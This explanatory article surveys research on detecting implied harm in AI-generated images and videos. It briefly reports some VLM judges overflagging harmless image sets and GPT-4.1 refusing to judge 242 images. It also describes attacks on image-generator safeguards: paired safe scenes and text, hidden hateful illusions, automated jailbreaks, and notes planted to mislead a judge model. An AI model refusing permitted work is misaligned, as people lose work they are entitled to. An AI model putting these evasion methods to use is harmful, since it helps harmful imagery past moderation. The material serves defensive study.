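Sometimes one of the harmless parts is text. A sign that reads "Safe to swim" is harmless, and so is a photograph of crocodiles on a riverbank, but a picture that combines them could get someone killed.

*Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,400 prompts for images that combine a safe scene with safe writing to produce something harmful. They cover hate speech, physical harm, fraud and pornography. GPT-4 wrote candidate prompts, and the researchers removed any whose scene or writing was unsafe on its own, then kept the strongest tenth of the rest for each subject.

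They tested nine generators, and GPT-4o labelled between 7.4% and 69.1% of the pictures unsafe, depending on the generator. DALL-E 3 was near the top at 68.2%, counting only pictures that passed its filters. Generators that spelled better generally produced more unsafe pictures, as did generators that followed prompts better in TwoHamsters. Poor spelling still limited even the best generators. DALL-E 3 got the whole text exactly right only 8.6% of the time, though misspelled signs were often still understandable.

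These rates are rough. On 482 pictures that people had also labelled, GPT-4o's labels matched theirs 74.3% of the time, and it labelled 24.3% of the safe pictures unsafe. If that error rate applied to every generator, even a perfectly safe one would score about 24%, yet one scored 7.4%. GPT-4o's error rate must therefore vary between generators, so small differences in the results mean little.

Liu and colleagues then tested prompt filters. For each unsafe prompt, they wrote four safe ones by removing or replacing either the scene or the writing, so a filter that passed everything would be right 80% of the time. The best accuracy was 80.3%, from OpenAI's moderation service on hate speech, and word lists scored just under 80%.

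The remedies did no better. When given worked examples and asked to reason step by step, OpenAI's o1-preview scored at most 71.0% and a smaller open model at most 73.9%. Latent Guard, which checks a prompt's embedding, scored 76.5% as published and 80.0% after training on prompts of this kind.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether these filters are useful. If o1-preview's test had the same mix of prompts, it could have scored 71% by catching every unsafe prompt and blocking 36% of the safe ones, or by catching none and blocking 11%. The first filter might be useful before a more careful check, but the second would be useless. The trained version of Latent Guard scored 80.0%, exactly what a filter that passes everything would get.

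Image classifiers also did badly. Q16 classified 65.0% of the hate-speech pictures correctly, while passing every picture would have scored 59.9%. On physical harm, Q16 scored 60.9%, while blocking every picture would have scored 57.5%.

### Reading the text with software

An obvious remedy is to extract the writing with optical character recognition (OCR) and run it through a text classifier. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested this with ToxicBench, a benchmark that combines 437 offensive words with 218 harmless scenes, such as a little panda holding a sign. Most of these words are offensive wherever they appear, so the images are closer to explicit harm and should be easier to detect than a misleading sign. The table shows the share of pictures that each method flagged.

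| Generator | OCR and text classifier | Stable Diffusion's filter | MultiHeaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 90.8% | 46.5% | 16.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 76.4% | 33.2% | 14.0% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 60.6% | 34.3% | 6.4% |
| SDXL | 49.7% | 27.5% | 6.6% |

Reading the text in an image clearly works better than using a filter trained on scenes. Its main weakness is that a generator may misspell a slur in a way that the text classifier misses but a person still recognizes at once. The low figure for SDXL probably exaggerates this problem, because some of its pictures may have contained no readable word.

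The text classifier flagged all the offensive words in the prompt, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy because the researchers had used the same classifier to choose the words. A word's meaning can also depend on the scene. A sign that reads "pig" is a label beside a farm animal but an insult beside a police officer, and the OCR output is the same in both cases. Classifying the extracted text alone therefore can't solve the problem that Liu and colleagues studied, although a system could pass the text and the picture to a model that considers them together.

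Kumar and colleagues also tried to stop image generators from writing offensive words. They made pairs of nearly identical pictures that differed in one word, then trained the model to produce the harmless picture when given the offensive prompt. They changed only the few layers that control writing. In a user study, people's recognition of offensive text fell from 78.7% to 26.6%. For misspelled offensive words, which weren't in the training data, it fell from 76.4% to 11.5%.

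But the change also made harmless text harder to read. People could read it 83.4% of the time before the change and 55.4% afterwards. That loss is too large for a product such as a poster maker, so a hosted service would do better to filter the prompt and the picture. The method is more useful for open-weight models.

### Messages hidden in optical illusions

In a hateful illusion, the generator arranges the light and dark parts of an ordinary scene so that they form a slur or a symbol. A person may notice the slur or symbol only from a distance, or when the picture is small. Unlike with a harmful pair, the difficulty is in noticing the content, which breaks the policy once seen.

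*Hate in Plain Sight* found that moderation classifiers miss at least three-quarters of images that hide hateful messages. The study started with 62 hateful messages and 1,860 generated pictures. Three annotators found the hidden message in 1,571 of the pictures. They saw it immediately in 1,031 and only after blurring or shrinking the picture in the other 540. Stable Diffusion's filter blocked 3% of the pictures.

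The study also tested nine vision-language models. GPT-4o recognized all the hateful messages when they were shown plainly, but only 2.3% of the hidden slurs and 3.2% of the hidden symbols. Its errors therefore came from failing to detect the hidden content, not from being unable to recognize its meaning. The best result by any model was 10.2%, even with step-by-step search instructions. When the hidden content was ordinary digits, no model identified more than 9.5% of them.

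CLIP has the same weakness. Its embeddings grouped the illusions by scene, regardless of the hidden message. This may be because such illusions were rare when its developers collected the training data.

Blurring helps because it removes small details and leaves large shapes. Suppose a row of pixels has brightness values of 90, 110, 90, 110 in one area and 60, 80, 60, 80 in the next. Averaging neighbouring pixels gives 100 throughout the first area and 70 throughout the second. The fine pattern disappears and the boundary between the two areas becomes obvious. Increasing the contrast then makes the boundary clearer.

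Blurring the images and then adjusting their contrast raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70% and Q16's from 21% to 82%. These figures cover only hateful images, so they don't show whether the filters also began to flag harmless ones.

Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, found that false alarms are a serious problem. They included harmless illusions that hid digits and measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless pictures that pass. Filters that relied on one fixed change to the picture, such as blurring, reached at most about 60%, compared with 50% for chance.

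Their own system makes seven versions of each picture. One is the original, and the others include a blurred version, one with stronger contrast, one that emphasises edges and three that separate a shape from its background. The system makes the same versions of every message in a library of known slurs and symbols. For picture x and message j, it calculates

$$S_j(x) = \tau \sum_{k=1}^{7} \alpha_k(x)\, \cos\!\left(\mathbf{z}_x^{(k)}, \mathbf{z}_j^{(k)}\right)$$

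where **z** is the embedding of version k, τ is a learned scale and the weights α_k(x) depend on the picture. The best match identifies the message. A separate part of the network decides whether the picture is harmful.

The system reached a balanced accuracy of 93.2%, with a recall of 95.9% and false alarms on 9.4% of the harmless illusions. A system trained only on the original pictures reached 79.5%, and one that gave all seven versions of each picture equal weight reached 89.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from using several versions of each picture, and learning which versions to trust added another 4.1 points.

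*Hate in Plain Sight* had already reported 93.8% accuracy for a version of CLIP retrained on the illusions. But it split the pictures at random, so the same hidden message could appear in both training and testing. Chen and Soydaner used different messages for training and testing, so their result is more convincing. Their harmless test pictures were all illusions, though, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary photographs is unknown.

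Shrinking the picture takes less computation than making seven versions, but how well it works depends on the model. In earlier work, shrinking gave a 72-billion-parameter vision-language model nearly perfect scores on 112 illusions. Chen and Soydaner found that it lowered the score of a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family from 17.0% to 2.7%, apparently because too little detail was left. Asking the small model about the transformed versions raised its score to 98.2%. That test counted an answer as correct if any version produced it, and every picture in it had a hidden message.

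Resolution also affects the detection of a related trick, which spells a harmful word in large letters made of many small harmless words such as "love" and "peace". *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art Across Construction Modes* (2026) tests eight vision-language models at ten image sizes to estimate the sizes at which detection fails.

A platform can add a new slur or symbol to Chen and Soydaner's library without retraining the whole system. But somebody has to know about it first, and the system did worse on families of symbols it hadn't been trained on. Most of the hateful pictures it missed contained faint symbols, some of which it mistook for digits. Chen and Soydaner recommend that people review its decisions, and the system shows reviewers which version of the picture it relied on and which message it matched.

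## Vision-language models as judges of implied harm

Nobody can list in advance every pair of harmless things that together mean something harmful, so a checker needs general knowledge of the world. Vision-language models (VLMs) take images and text as input and answer in text. They have some of this knowledge because most of them combine an image encoder with a language model trained on huge amounts of text about crime, religion, history and many other subjects. Such a model might infer that a syringe beside white powder suggests drug use, even if nobody had labelled a picture of the two together. A VLM judge is a VLM that a developer asks to decide whether an image breaks a stated policy.

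### From a policy to a verdict

In the simplest setup, the developer sends a general-purpose model the image, the text of the policy and a question such as "Does this image violate the policy?" The answer can be a yes or no, a score, or a written explanation with a verdict. The developer can change the policy by editing the text, whereas a classifier like Q16 would need retraining.

A score comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible next words. Google's guard model *ShieldGemma 2* calculates

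$$s = \frac{e^{L_\text{Yes}/T} + \alpha}{e^{L_\text{Yes}/T} + e^{L_\text{No}/T} + 2\alpha}$$

where L is the logarithm of the probability of "Yes" or "No", and T and α are settings that make the score more or less extreme. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 and "No" 0.1. With T = 1 and α = 0, the score is 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. Setting α to 0.1 pulls it towards one half, to 0.67. A children's app could block everything above 0.3 and a news archive only what scores above 0.9.

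An explanation helps a human reviewer check the verdict, but the model may not have based its verdict on that explanation. LlavaGuard, another guard model, gives its safety rating first, then the category and finally a rationale, so the rationale justifies a decision the model has already made. Some newer judges write their analysis first so that it can influence the verdict.

### Guards trained for the job

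A general model may describe a picture well and still apply the policy badly. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) found in *LlavaGuard* that their base model, before fine-tuning, hardly changed its verdicts when they changed the policy. They fine-tuned versions with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on pictures that people had labelled under nine categories of harm. To teach the models to follow the policy text, they also took unsafe pictures, changed the policy to allow the relevant category, and changed the label to "safe".

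The table shows results on the paper's own test set. The last column, calculated from a combined score in the paper, shows how often a model passed a picture once the policy allowed it.

| Model | Recall | Balanced accuracy | Passed after policy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision (Meta) | 0.6% | 50.3% | 100% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 45.2% | 66.9% | 55% |
| ImageGuard | 83.3% | 71.0% | 17% |
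| GPT-4o | 56.0% | 72.9% | 82% |
| LlavaGuard, 7 billion parameters | 91.4% | 90.8% | 89% |

ImageGuard had learned one fixed policy and mostly kept applying it when the policy changed. Llama Guard 3's 100% score doesn't show that it can adapt to a new policy, because it passes almost every image anyway. Each policy change in the test removed a prohibition, so the results don't show whether LlavaGuard can enforce a new one.

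LlavaGuard can make distinctions that Q16 could not. It assigned about 36,000 ImageNet photographs to the weapons and drugs category but judged only 11,000 of them to be violations. But its results depend heavily on whose policy the test uses. Under Google's policy, it wrongly flagged 60% of the UnsafeBench pictures that Google's team considered free of forbidden violence, compared with 4% for ShieldGemma 2. It also missed more than half of the harmful pairs of individually harmless concepts.

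ShieldGemma 2, a 4-billion-parameter model, comes with policies on sexual content, violence and dangerous activities. Its F1 for sexual images was 88.6% on Google's internal set of generated pictures, but 64.2% on the relabelled UnsafeBench pictures, where GPT-4o mini scored 57.1%. Google's team instructed the model that its decision "should not include any interpretation outside of the safety policy". This makes its decisions more predictable, but detecting implied harm requires interpretation. The team also says that the model's scope excludes harm that arises from a picture combined with the writing on it.

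Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* describes a guard for conversations with AI models. According to Meta, the guard answers "safe" or "unsafe" and lists any categories violated. Unlike its predecessor, it accepts several images at once, but that doesn't mean it can work out what they imply together.

### Splitting a policy into yes-or-no conditions

A developer who has no labelled images can instead make the policy easier to apply. *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, CVPR 2025) presents CLUE, a method that breaks each rule into conditions a general VLM can check one at a time.

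First, a language model rates each rule's objectivity from 1 to 10 and rewrites any rule that scores below 9. In one rule about poses, the researchers replaced "suggestive" with a measurable angle. Accuracy was 74% with the old wording and 98% with the new, but they seem to have generated separate test pictures for each version, so one set may have been easier.

Next, CLUE uses CLIP to skip rules that have little to do with the picture. This removed 67% of the rules while keeping 96.6% of those that a picture actually broke. A language model has already split each rule into conditions. For example, a rule against showing fatal injuries becomes:

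1. A person or an animal is visible.
2. The body has visible, bloody injuries.
3. The injuries suggest imminent death.

The picture breaks the rule only if all three are true. For each condition c, CLUE compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No":

$$M(x,c) = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

A threshold of 0.5 works badly because VLMs expect some answers before they have any picture. One model tended to answer "No" to the third condition even when it was true. CLUE therefore asks the same question without a picture and calls the result M(∅, c). It accepts the condition if

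$$M(x,c) - M(\varnothing,c) > 0.8\,[1 - M(\varnothing,c)]$$

and rejects it if the difference is below −0.3 M(∅, c). If the score without a picture is 0.10, CLUE accepts anything above 0.82 and rejects anything below 0.07.

If the score falls in between, such as 0.75, CLUE removes the part of the picture that the condition is about and asks again. If the score drops by more than 0.6, say to 0.10, that part must have been the reason for the "Yes", and CLUE accepts the condition. This guards against a VLM inferring a wound from blood elsewhere in the scene. If the case is still unclear, the VLM reasons about it in writing.

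Wang and colleagues tested CLUE on about 1,400 generated pictures, half of which broke a rule and half of which narrowly avoided it. With a 76-billion-parameter VLM, CLUE had 95.9% recall and 94.8% accuracy. When the same model received the whole policy in one question, its accuracy was 85.5%, and asking it to reason step by step lowered this to 82.2%. CLUE helped small models more, and one with 7 billion parameters improved from 68.0% to 86.3%.

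In tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 66.6% without the corrected probabilities and to 82.7% without splitting the rules into conditions. Most of the gain therefore came from correcting the probabilities for the model's biases.

CLUE's rules all describe visible content, and the test contained no implied harm. A developer could write conditions for a harmful combination, such as "a holy book is visible" and "it is in a rubbish bin", but somebody has to think of the combination first. The CLIP step might also discard the relevant rule before the VLM could apply it, because CLIP tends to place harmful combinations among pictures of their harmless parts. Objective rules can also be far too broad. One of CLUE's rules forbids any picture of a person taking a shower or bath, which would block an ordinary shampoo advertisement.

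### Harm spread over several pictures

People often post several pictures together, and the set can convey a harmful message that no single picture does. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (Lv, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pictures showing scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down. Each picture could be harmless on its own, but together they suggest an overdose.

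The researchers collected 1,434 harmful image sets in seven categories: gore, regulated goods, sexual content, violence, financial crime, self-harm and hate. For most of these, a language model wrote a harmful scenario and divided the clues among several pictures so that each was safe alone. Two image generators then drew the pictures. The remaining sets came from existing collections of multi-image puzzles.

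Three general models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, labelled the sets. When they disagreed, two of four human annotators reviewed the set independently. The researchers matched the harmful sets with an equal number of safe ones and kept 287 of each for testing. The table shows how often each system gave the right answer.

| System | Harmful sets flagged | Safe sets passed | Accuracy |
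|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 5.6% | 99.3% | 52.4% |
| Alibaba's moderation service | 10.5% | 95.1% | 52.8% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 16.4% | 96.5% | 56.5% |
| Tencent's moderation service | 30.0% | 83.3% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45.0% | 96.2% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6% | 93.7% | 84.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 80.8% | 77.4% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1% | 81.2% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 67.3% | 80.7% |
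| MiShield-8B, trained for this task | 92.0% | 90.2% | 91.1% |

Llama Guard 4 did worst even though it accepts several images. The moderation services accept only one, so the researchers combined each set into a single picture. That format also made the task harder for general models, with recall falling from 75.6% to 58.5% for GPT-5.4 and from 94.1% to 64.1% for Claude. OpenAI's service also doesn't check images for hate, regulated goods or financial crime, which made up 48% of the harmful sets, so its 16% score reflects narrow coverage as well as poor detection.

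Claude found more of the harmful sets than any other model, but it did not label 94 of the 287 safe sets as safe. Its reported precision of 85.2% implies that it flagged only 47 of those 94 as harmful. It may have given no usable verdict on the other 47, or the paper may contain an error. If Claude flagged only 47, its false-alarm rate was about 16%, half the rate the table suggests.

The general models may also have had an advantage, because their shared answer counted as the correct one wherever all three agreed on a set. Their scores could therefore be too high. But newer models have since replaced all three and may do better.

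### How MiShield learns to connect clues

MiShield is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that Lv and colleagues trained to write a short analysis before its verdict. A more capable model produced the examples in three steps:

1. It listed three to five important things in each picture, such as objects, people and gestures.
2. It identified relations between things in different pictures.
3. It explained what the whole set implied and whether that was safe.

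The researchers then had the analysis cut to three sentences, one for each step, to remove details that didn't affect the verdict. They trained MiShield to reproduce both the sentences and the label.

To find out which step mattered, the researchers removed one sentence at a time from the training examples. Accuracy fell from 91.1% to 88.0% without the list of objects, to 90.1% without the relations and to 90.4% without the explanation. On 574 test sets, that is 18, 6 and 4 more mistakes. Only the first drop is large enough to mean much. It suggests that noticing the right objects matters more than explaining the connection between them. The researchers didn't train a version on labels alone, so the test can't show how much of MiShield's improvement comes from reasoning rather than from 2,294 labelled examples.

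Lv and colleagues say they ran this test on their 4-billion-parameter model, but the complete version's score matches that of their 8-billion-parameter model, and elsewhere they report 87.6% for the smaller one. This inconsistency makes the small differences even less reliable.

MiShield mistook some suspicious but harmless scenes for illegal trade or hidden explosives. It also judged some harmful sets to be harmless, for example by mistaking pills beside a digital scale for sweets and their packaging. It did better on regulated goods and violence than on gore, where red liquid might be paint, and sexual content, where a picture might be ordinary fashion.

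Training on sets of images did not make the model worse at judging single images. On UnsafeBench, it was right 77.9% of the time, compared with 76.3% for GPT-5.4. Four people checked 200 of its results. They agreed with 88% of the labels and considered 84.5% of the analyses reasonable.

The main caveat is that most of the harmful sets were generated, with the clues neatly divided among the pictures. MiShield learned from sets made in the same way as those in the test, while real posts include holiday photographs, jokes and pictures with no connection at all. Real posts are also mostly harmless. If one set in a hundred were harmful, MiShield's error rates would give it a precision of

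$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.920}{0.01 \times 0.920 + 0.99 \times 0.098} \approx 0.09$$

so about ten of every eleven sets it flagged would be harmless.

### Connecting a picture with the words on it

Judging a picture with writing on it requires the same kind of connection, and researchers have tried to find where VLMs fail to make it. Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, built a test called MuPHI from the earlier collection of safe scenes and safe writing that become harmful together. They used ordinary software to add the writing to generated pictures, so that spelling mistakes wouldn't confuse the result. For harmless examples, they put a different phrase on the same picture, so a judge can't get both versions right by recognizing the scene alone.

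MuPHI has 659 harmful and 971 harmless pictures. Saha and colleagues scored models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two groups. GPT-5.5 scored 81.1% when asked a plain question. The six open-weight models scored between 45.9% and 67.3%, and the largest, with 32 billion parameters, scored lowest.

The researchers then told the models to describe the picture and the text separately before considering them together. The open-weight models improved by an average of 17.5 points, but GPT-5.5 fell to 77.7%. Unlike GPT-5.5, the open-weight models had been flagging too many harmless pictures. On real internet memes, ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores of six of the seven models, so instructions that help on one test can lower scores on another.

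In one example, a machine with banknotes coming out of it carries the words "look like a million bucks", a joke about counterfeiting. One model correctly described the machine, the money and the idiom, but called the picture harmless because the idiom is a compliment. This kind of mistake was common. An automatic grader found that the open-weight models described the picture and the writing adequately at least 87.5% of the time, but explained why the combination was harmful only 52% to 76% of the time.

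The pairs gave stronger evidence because they didn't depend on a grader. When Saha and colleagues changed the words so that the correct answer changed, no model got both versions right more than 35% of the time. On pairs of memes with the same words but different pictures, the best result was 25%.

Ordinary training on labels raises a model's scores but doesn't necessarily teach it to connect a meme's picture with its text. One existing method reached a macro-F1 of 80.8% on the meme dataset it was trained on, but only 47.3% and 49.8% on two others. Saha and colleagues therefore developed CHIL, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for finding the relevant evidence in the picture and text, connecting the two, and giving a verdict that follows from its reasoning.

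CHIL improved results on 81% of tests on unfamiliar datasets, with an average gain of 2.5 points. The share of pairs that models got completely right rose by at most 3.8 points when the text changed and at most 5.4 points when the image changed. These gains support rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer, but they are small compared with the remaining gap.

### Where models and people disagree

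Testing a judge against people also shows which harms it tends to overlook. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared automatic moderation systems with human ratings of 1,500 generated pictures. The systems had high precision but low recall, and were poor at flagging stereotypes and hate. They failed to recognize the harm in the pictures themselves. Clever wording can't explain the misses, because the prompts were openly vulgar.

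Model judges can be too harsh as well as too lenient. *IMPLICIT-Bench* compared people's and VLMs' ratings of how stereotyped pictures were, on a scale from 0 to 5. For a picture of someone driving a golf cart to help a guest at a resort, people gave an average of 4.25 because of the combination of race and service work, while Qwen3-VL gave 0. For a woman in a home office with hunting trophies on the wall, people gave 0.42, while Qwen3-VL and Google's Gemma 4 both gave 4. Apparently the models associated the trophies with men and ignored that the picture showed a woman. The researchers chose these cases for their large disagreements, so the examples don't show how common either kind of error is.

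A second VLM may not catch the first one's mistakes. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) tested this on a task unrelated to safety, judging whether pictures followed their prompts. It compared a generator trained by reinforcement learning with one that made 16 pictures, from which a VLM picked the best. On prompts about where objects should be, people put the trained generator ahead by 37 and 39 percentage points in two checks. Its lead was only 6.3 and 10.1 points when a VLM judged the pictures, and 16.5 points both times with a judge from another model family. Both judges had passed many of the wrong pictures selected by the VLM that chose from the 16. A service that uses one VLM to select safe pictures and another to measure their safety could overestimate its success in the same way.

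### Implied harm in short videos

A video adds speech, music and timing, any of which can change what the pictures mean. For *Beyond the Explicit*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 7,110 short videos from six platforms, including Douyin, Instagram and X. They labelled 3,190 as harmful and put 566 of these in a category for implied harm, which covers videos that promote or normalize harmful social values. One uses its pictures, sound and on-screen text to present a partner's pregnancy as a reason to leave.

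Ten annotators agreed well on the labels, with a kappa of 0.79 for the implied-harm category, but they had also collected the videos, helped define the categories and trained together on example cases. People without that preparation might agree less. Many platforms would also allow some of these videos, treating them as only bad advice or bad taste.

Li and colleagues built a judge called DeepHarm-VL around Qwen3-VL. It receives 60 frames from a video, its transcript, a description of the speaker's emotions and a list of background sounds. The model first picks a likely category of harm, then checks the evidence again in a second round using detailed criteria and examples for that category.

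On the 172 test videos with implied harm, the plain model chose the right category 27 times and DeepHarm-VL 73 times. DeepHarm-VL wrongly applied the category 19 times, compared with 16 for the plain model, so indiscriminate flagging doesn't explain the gain. It miscategorized the other 99 videos, though it may have flagged some of them as another kind of harm. Its F1 for implied harm was 55.3%, compared with 80.0% for violence, pornography and terror.

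Across all kinds of harm, DeepHarm-VL was right 91.1% of the time. Its reported scores imply that it missed about 171 of 963 harmful videos and wrongly flagged about 20 of 1,176 harmless ones. A platform that looked only at overall accuracy could easily overlook how much weaker the system is on implied harm.

Both additions helped. F1 for implied harm fell to 49.6% without the second round, even though the model still received all the criteria at once, and to 48.9% without the descriptions of emotions and sounds. Tone of voice can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so a transcript alone leaves out evidence that a viewer would use.

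### Does better reasoning solve the problem?

Reasoning helps most when a model detects the relevant details but doesn't connect them. This was the usual failure on MuPHI, and both MiShield and DeepHarm-VL outperformed their base models. More capable models should gradually solve this problem, but it isn't the only one.

However, a model that is more sensitive to hidden meanings can also detect ones that aren't there. In one of Lv and colleagues' safe sets, people exchange cash for tickets or collectibles and keep handwritten records. GPT-5.4 classified this as an illegal deal, while MiShield correctly identified it as a hobby. GPT-5.4 also missed a real warning of self-harm that MiShield detected, so making GPT-5.4 more or less sensitive overall wouldn't have corrected both errors. A judge needs to be trained and tested on harmless lookalikes as well as harmful examples.

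Reasoning can't supply facts that a judge model never learned, such as the meaning of a local insult or a new extremist code. *Bridging the Scale Gap* (2026) argues that automated testing lacks the cultural and linguistic knowledge to find subtle failures, which particularly affect people from underrepresented communities. Its method starts with prompts written by people and uses a model to generate more. Similarly, people from the affected groups could write examples and explanations to add to the judge's policy. The judge could use these without retraining, but somebody would have to keep them current.

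Computing time limits how much reasoning a large service can use on each picture. CLUE took 22 seconds per picture with its fastest model on one A100 graphics processor, and 102 seconds with its most accurate model on four. People make 4 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's tools, and checking them all with the fastest version would need about 147,000 such processors running constantly. The smallest LlavaGuard takes 0.075 seconds per picture and would need about 500.

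A common way to save money is to have a cheap classifier check every picture and send only the doubtful ones to the slower judge. This works for explicit harm but less well for implied harm, because the classifier may give a picture of harmless objects a high safety score and never send it to the judge. A service could also send the judge a random sample of pictures, or pictures from accounts with a history of refused requests. Wang and colleagues suggest instead using the slower judge to label pictures and then training a small model on the labels. The small model would be fast, but it would also learn the judge's mistakes.

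Finally, people can mislead the judge with small changes to the pixels, as the UnsafeBench tests showed. *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (2025) found that models could identify the people and objects in a scene but miss a harmful word that their arrangement spelled out. Irrelevant material can also affect a verdict without any attack. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) tested thirteen VLMs as judges of text and found that pictures they should have ignored made their labels less stable and gave them no useful information.

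A VLM judge follows instructions written in ordinary language, which gives it a further weakness that Q16 and similar classifiers lack. Someone could include a note to the judge in a prompt or picture, assuring it that the content is safe. A developer can tell the judge to treat such text as evidence and never as an instruction, but should test whether it does. Longer reasoning may not help, since it gives a misleading note more chances to influence the answer.

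## Measuring how much unsafe imagery gets through

A judge's mistakes also distort research on safety filters, because most studies let an automatic judge decide which attacks succeeded. One research group reported an attack success rate of 85.71% against OpenAI's DALL-E 3, and another reported 31.33%. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company White Circle, points out that such figures rest on different judges, different kinds of unsafe content and different ways of counting attempts. When the study reran several earlier attacks on DALL-E 3 under one strict standard, the success rates fell to nearly zero.

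### How the judge changes the result

Kharlapenko and colleagues themselves labelled about 1,300 generated images as "no or weak violation", "borderline" or "explicit violation", and counted only explicit violations as successes. They then checked several automatic judges against these labels. One was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they had calibrated by giving it written criteria, revising these after studying its false alarms, and choosing a score threshold that fitted the human labels.

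One set contained 189 images from DALL-E 3, and people had labelled 53 of them (28%) as explicit nudity. The last column of the table, calculated from precision and recall, shows the success rate a study would have reported if it had relied on each judge.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share of images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 67% | 8% | 3% |
| LAION's detector | 25% | 11% | 13% |
| Gemini, calibrated | 67% | 70% | 29% |
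| Q16 | 27% | 57% | 59% |
| InternVL2 | 35% | 79% | 63% |

The same pictures could therefore give a success rate of 3% or 63%. Q16's poor result is unsurprising, since its developers did not design it to find nudity, but NudeNet's poor result is surprising.

On four well-guarded generators, NudeNet's recall for nudity ranged from 5% to 24%. On Leonardo.ai, a more permissive service, it was 55%. The likely reason for the gap is that the well-guarded services had already blocked the pictures that a detector like NudeNet finds easily. On the same four generators, InternVL2, a general vision-language model, had a recall of 79% to 95% but a precision of only 19% to 35%.

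A reader who knows a judge's precision and recall can correct a reported rate. The flagged share times the precision gives the share of images that the judge flagged correctly, and so does the true share times the recall. Therefore

$$\text{true rate} = \text{reported rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

For InternVL2, 63% × 0.35 / 0.79 gives 28%, which matches the human labels.

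This correction can fail on a new set of images, because precision drops when violations are rarer. Recall r and the false-alarm rate f usually carry over better, and they give

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} - f}{r - f}$$

InternVL2 flagged about 57.4% of the harmless DALL-E 3 images. If it flagged 60% of the images from a new attack, the first formula would put the true rate at 27%, but the second would give (0.600 − 0.574) / (0.792 − 0.574), or roughly 12%. With such a poor judge, a small error in any input greatly changes the answer, so it is better to use another judge than to correct this one.

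The judge's threshold matters as much as the choice of judge model. On a set of 582 images, 37% of them explicit, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge would have given a success rate of about 45% at a threshold of 0.7 and 15% at 0.8. At 0.7, the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro had a recall of only 30%, compared with 84% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Researchers who upgraded their judge but kept the old threshold would wrongly conclude that the generator had become much safer.

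Some models also refuse to judge images. GPT-4.1 refused 242 of the 582, and counting those refusals as "safe" would miss many violations.

### Attacks that exploit the judge

An automated attack keeps whatever its judge labels a success, so it collects the judge's false positives along with real violations. One attack that Kharlapenko and colleagues reran had a 100% success rate according to its own classifier, but calibrated Gemini found no violations when it rescored the same images.

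Not every fall to zero has this cause. SneakyPrompt passed DALL-E 2's filter 57% of the time in 2023 but scored 0% on DALL-E 3, where its own judge, NudeNet, also found no successes. Kharlapenko and colleagues used the original code and still reached 100% on an older open-weight model. So the drop came from changes in the generator and its safeguards, and the 57% figure was out of date. Two other attacks reached 92% and 96% on older models and 0% on DALL-E 3, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had to rebuild both with substitute language models.

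The strictness of the filter under test can have the same effect. In another test, the researchers kept the generator fixed and lowered the score at which OpenAI's moderation service blocked a picture from 0.85 to 0.05. The success rates of two attacks trained against the lenient setting fell from 13.0% and 8.3% to zero. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for the strict setting, which may well have blocked many harmless pictures too.

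### What counts as one attempt

The attack RPG-RT shows how much the denominator matters. On DALL-E 3, NudeNet counted a success for 17 of the attack's 33 prompts, or 52%, while Gemini found 3 violating images in 990 requests, or 0.3%. The attack made 30 requests for each prompt. The 3 images came from at most 3 prompts, so the calibrated rate per prompt was at most 9%. Using Gemini, the better judge, accounts for the fall from 52% to 9% or less, and counting requests instead of prompts accounts for the rest.

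In White Circle's own tests, every service the researchers tried still let forbidden images through. The headline figure of "up to 13%" is based on images that people confirmed as explicit nudity. The rates were 13.3% of prompts on DALL-E 3, 9.5% on Google's Nano Banana 2 and 3.3% on GPT-Image-2, OpenAI's newest model in the comparison.

Each prompt was tried three times and counted as a success if any try produced a violating image. On DALL-E 3, 13.3% of prompts succeeded, so the share of individual requests that produced a violating image was between 4.4%, if each successful prompt worked once, and 13.3%, if each worked all three times. The 13.3% comes from the final stage, which used only the methods that had already worked best. The rate in the earlier stage was 5.2%. People seem to have checked only the images that Gemini flagged, so the true rates would all be higher if Gemini missed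 violations.

The 13% covers one kind of content on three services, and other rates in the paper are higher. On Leonardo.ai, people confirmed successes for 40.1% of prompts. For self-harm on Nano Banana 2, the researchers estimated a rate of 47.0%.

The estimates for self-harm and similar categories are Gemini's rate multiplied by its precision, without dividing by its recall. For DALL-E 3 images about suicide, this lowered the rate from 21.4% to 10.1%. Gemini's recall there was only 37%, so a full correction would give about 27%, which is above the original 21.4%. Even the 27% is rough, because the success rate is calculated over prompts, while precision and recall are calculated over images.

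### How far people agree

All these corrections assume the human labels are correct, but the labellers often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity, 0.38 for self-harm, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hate. UnsafeBench's kappa of 0.47 is at the low end of the range for nudity.

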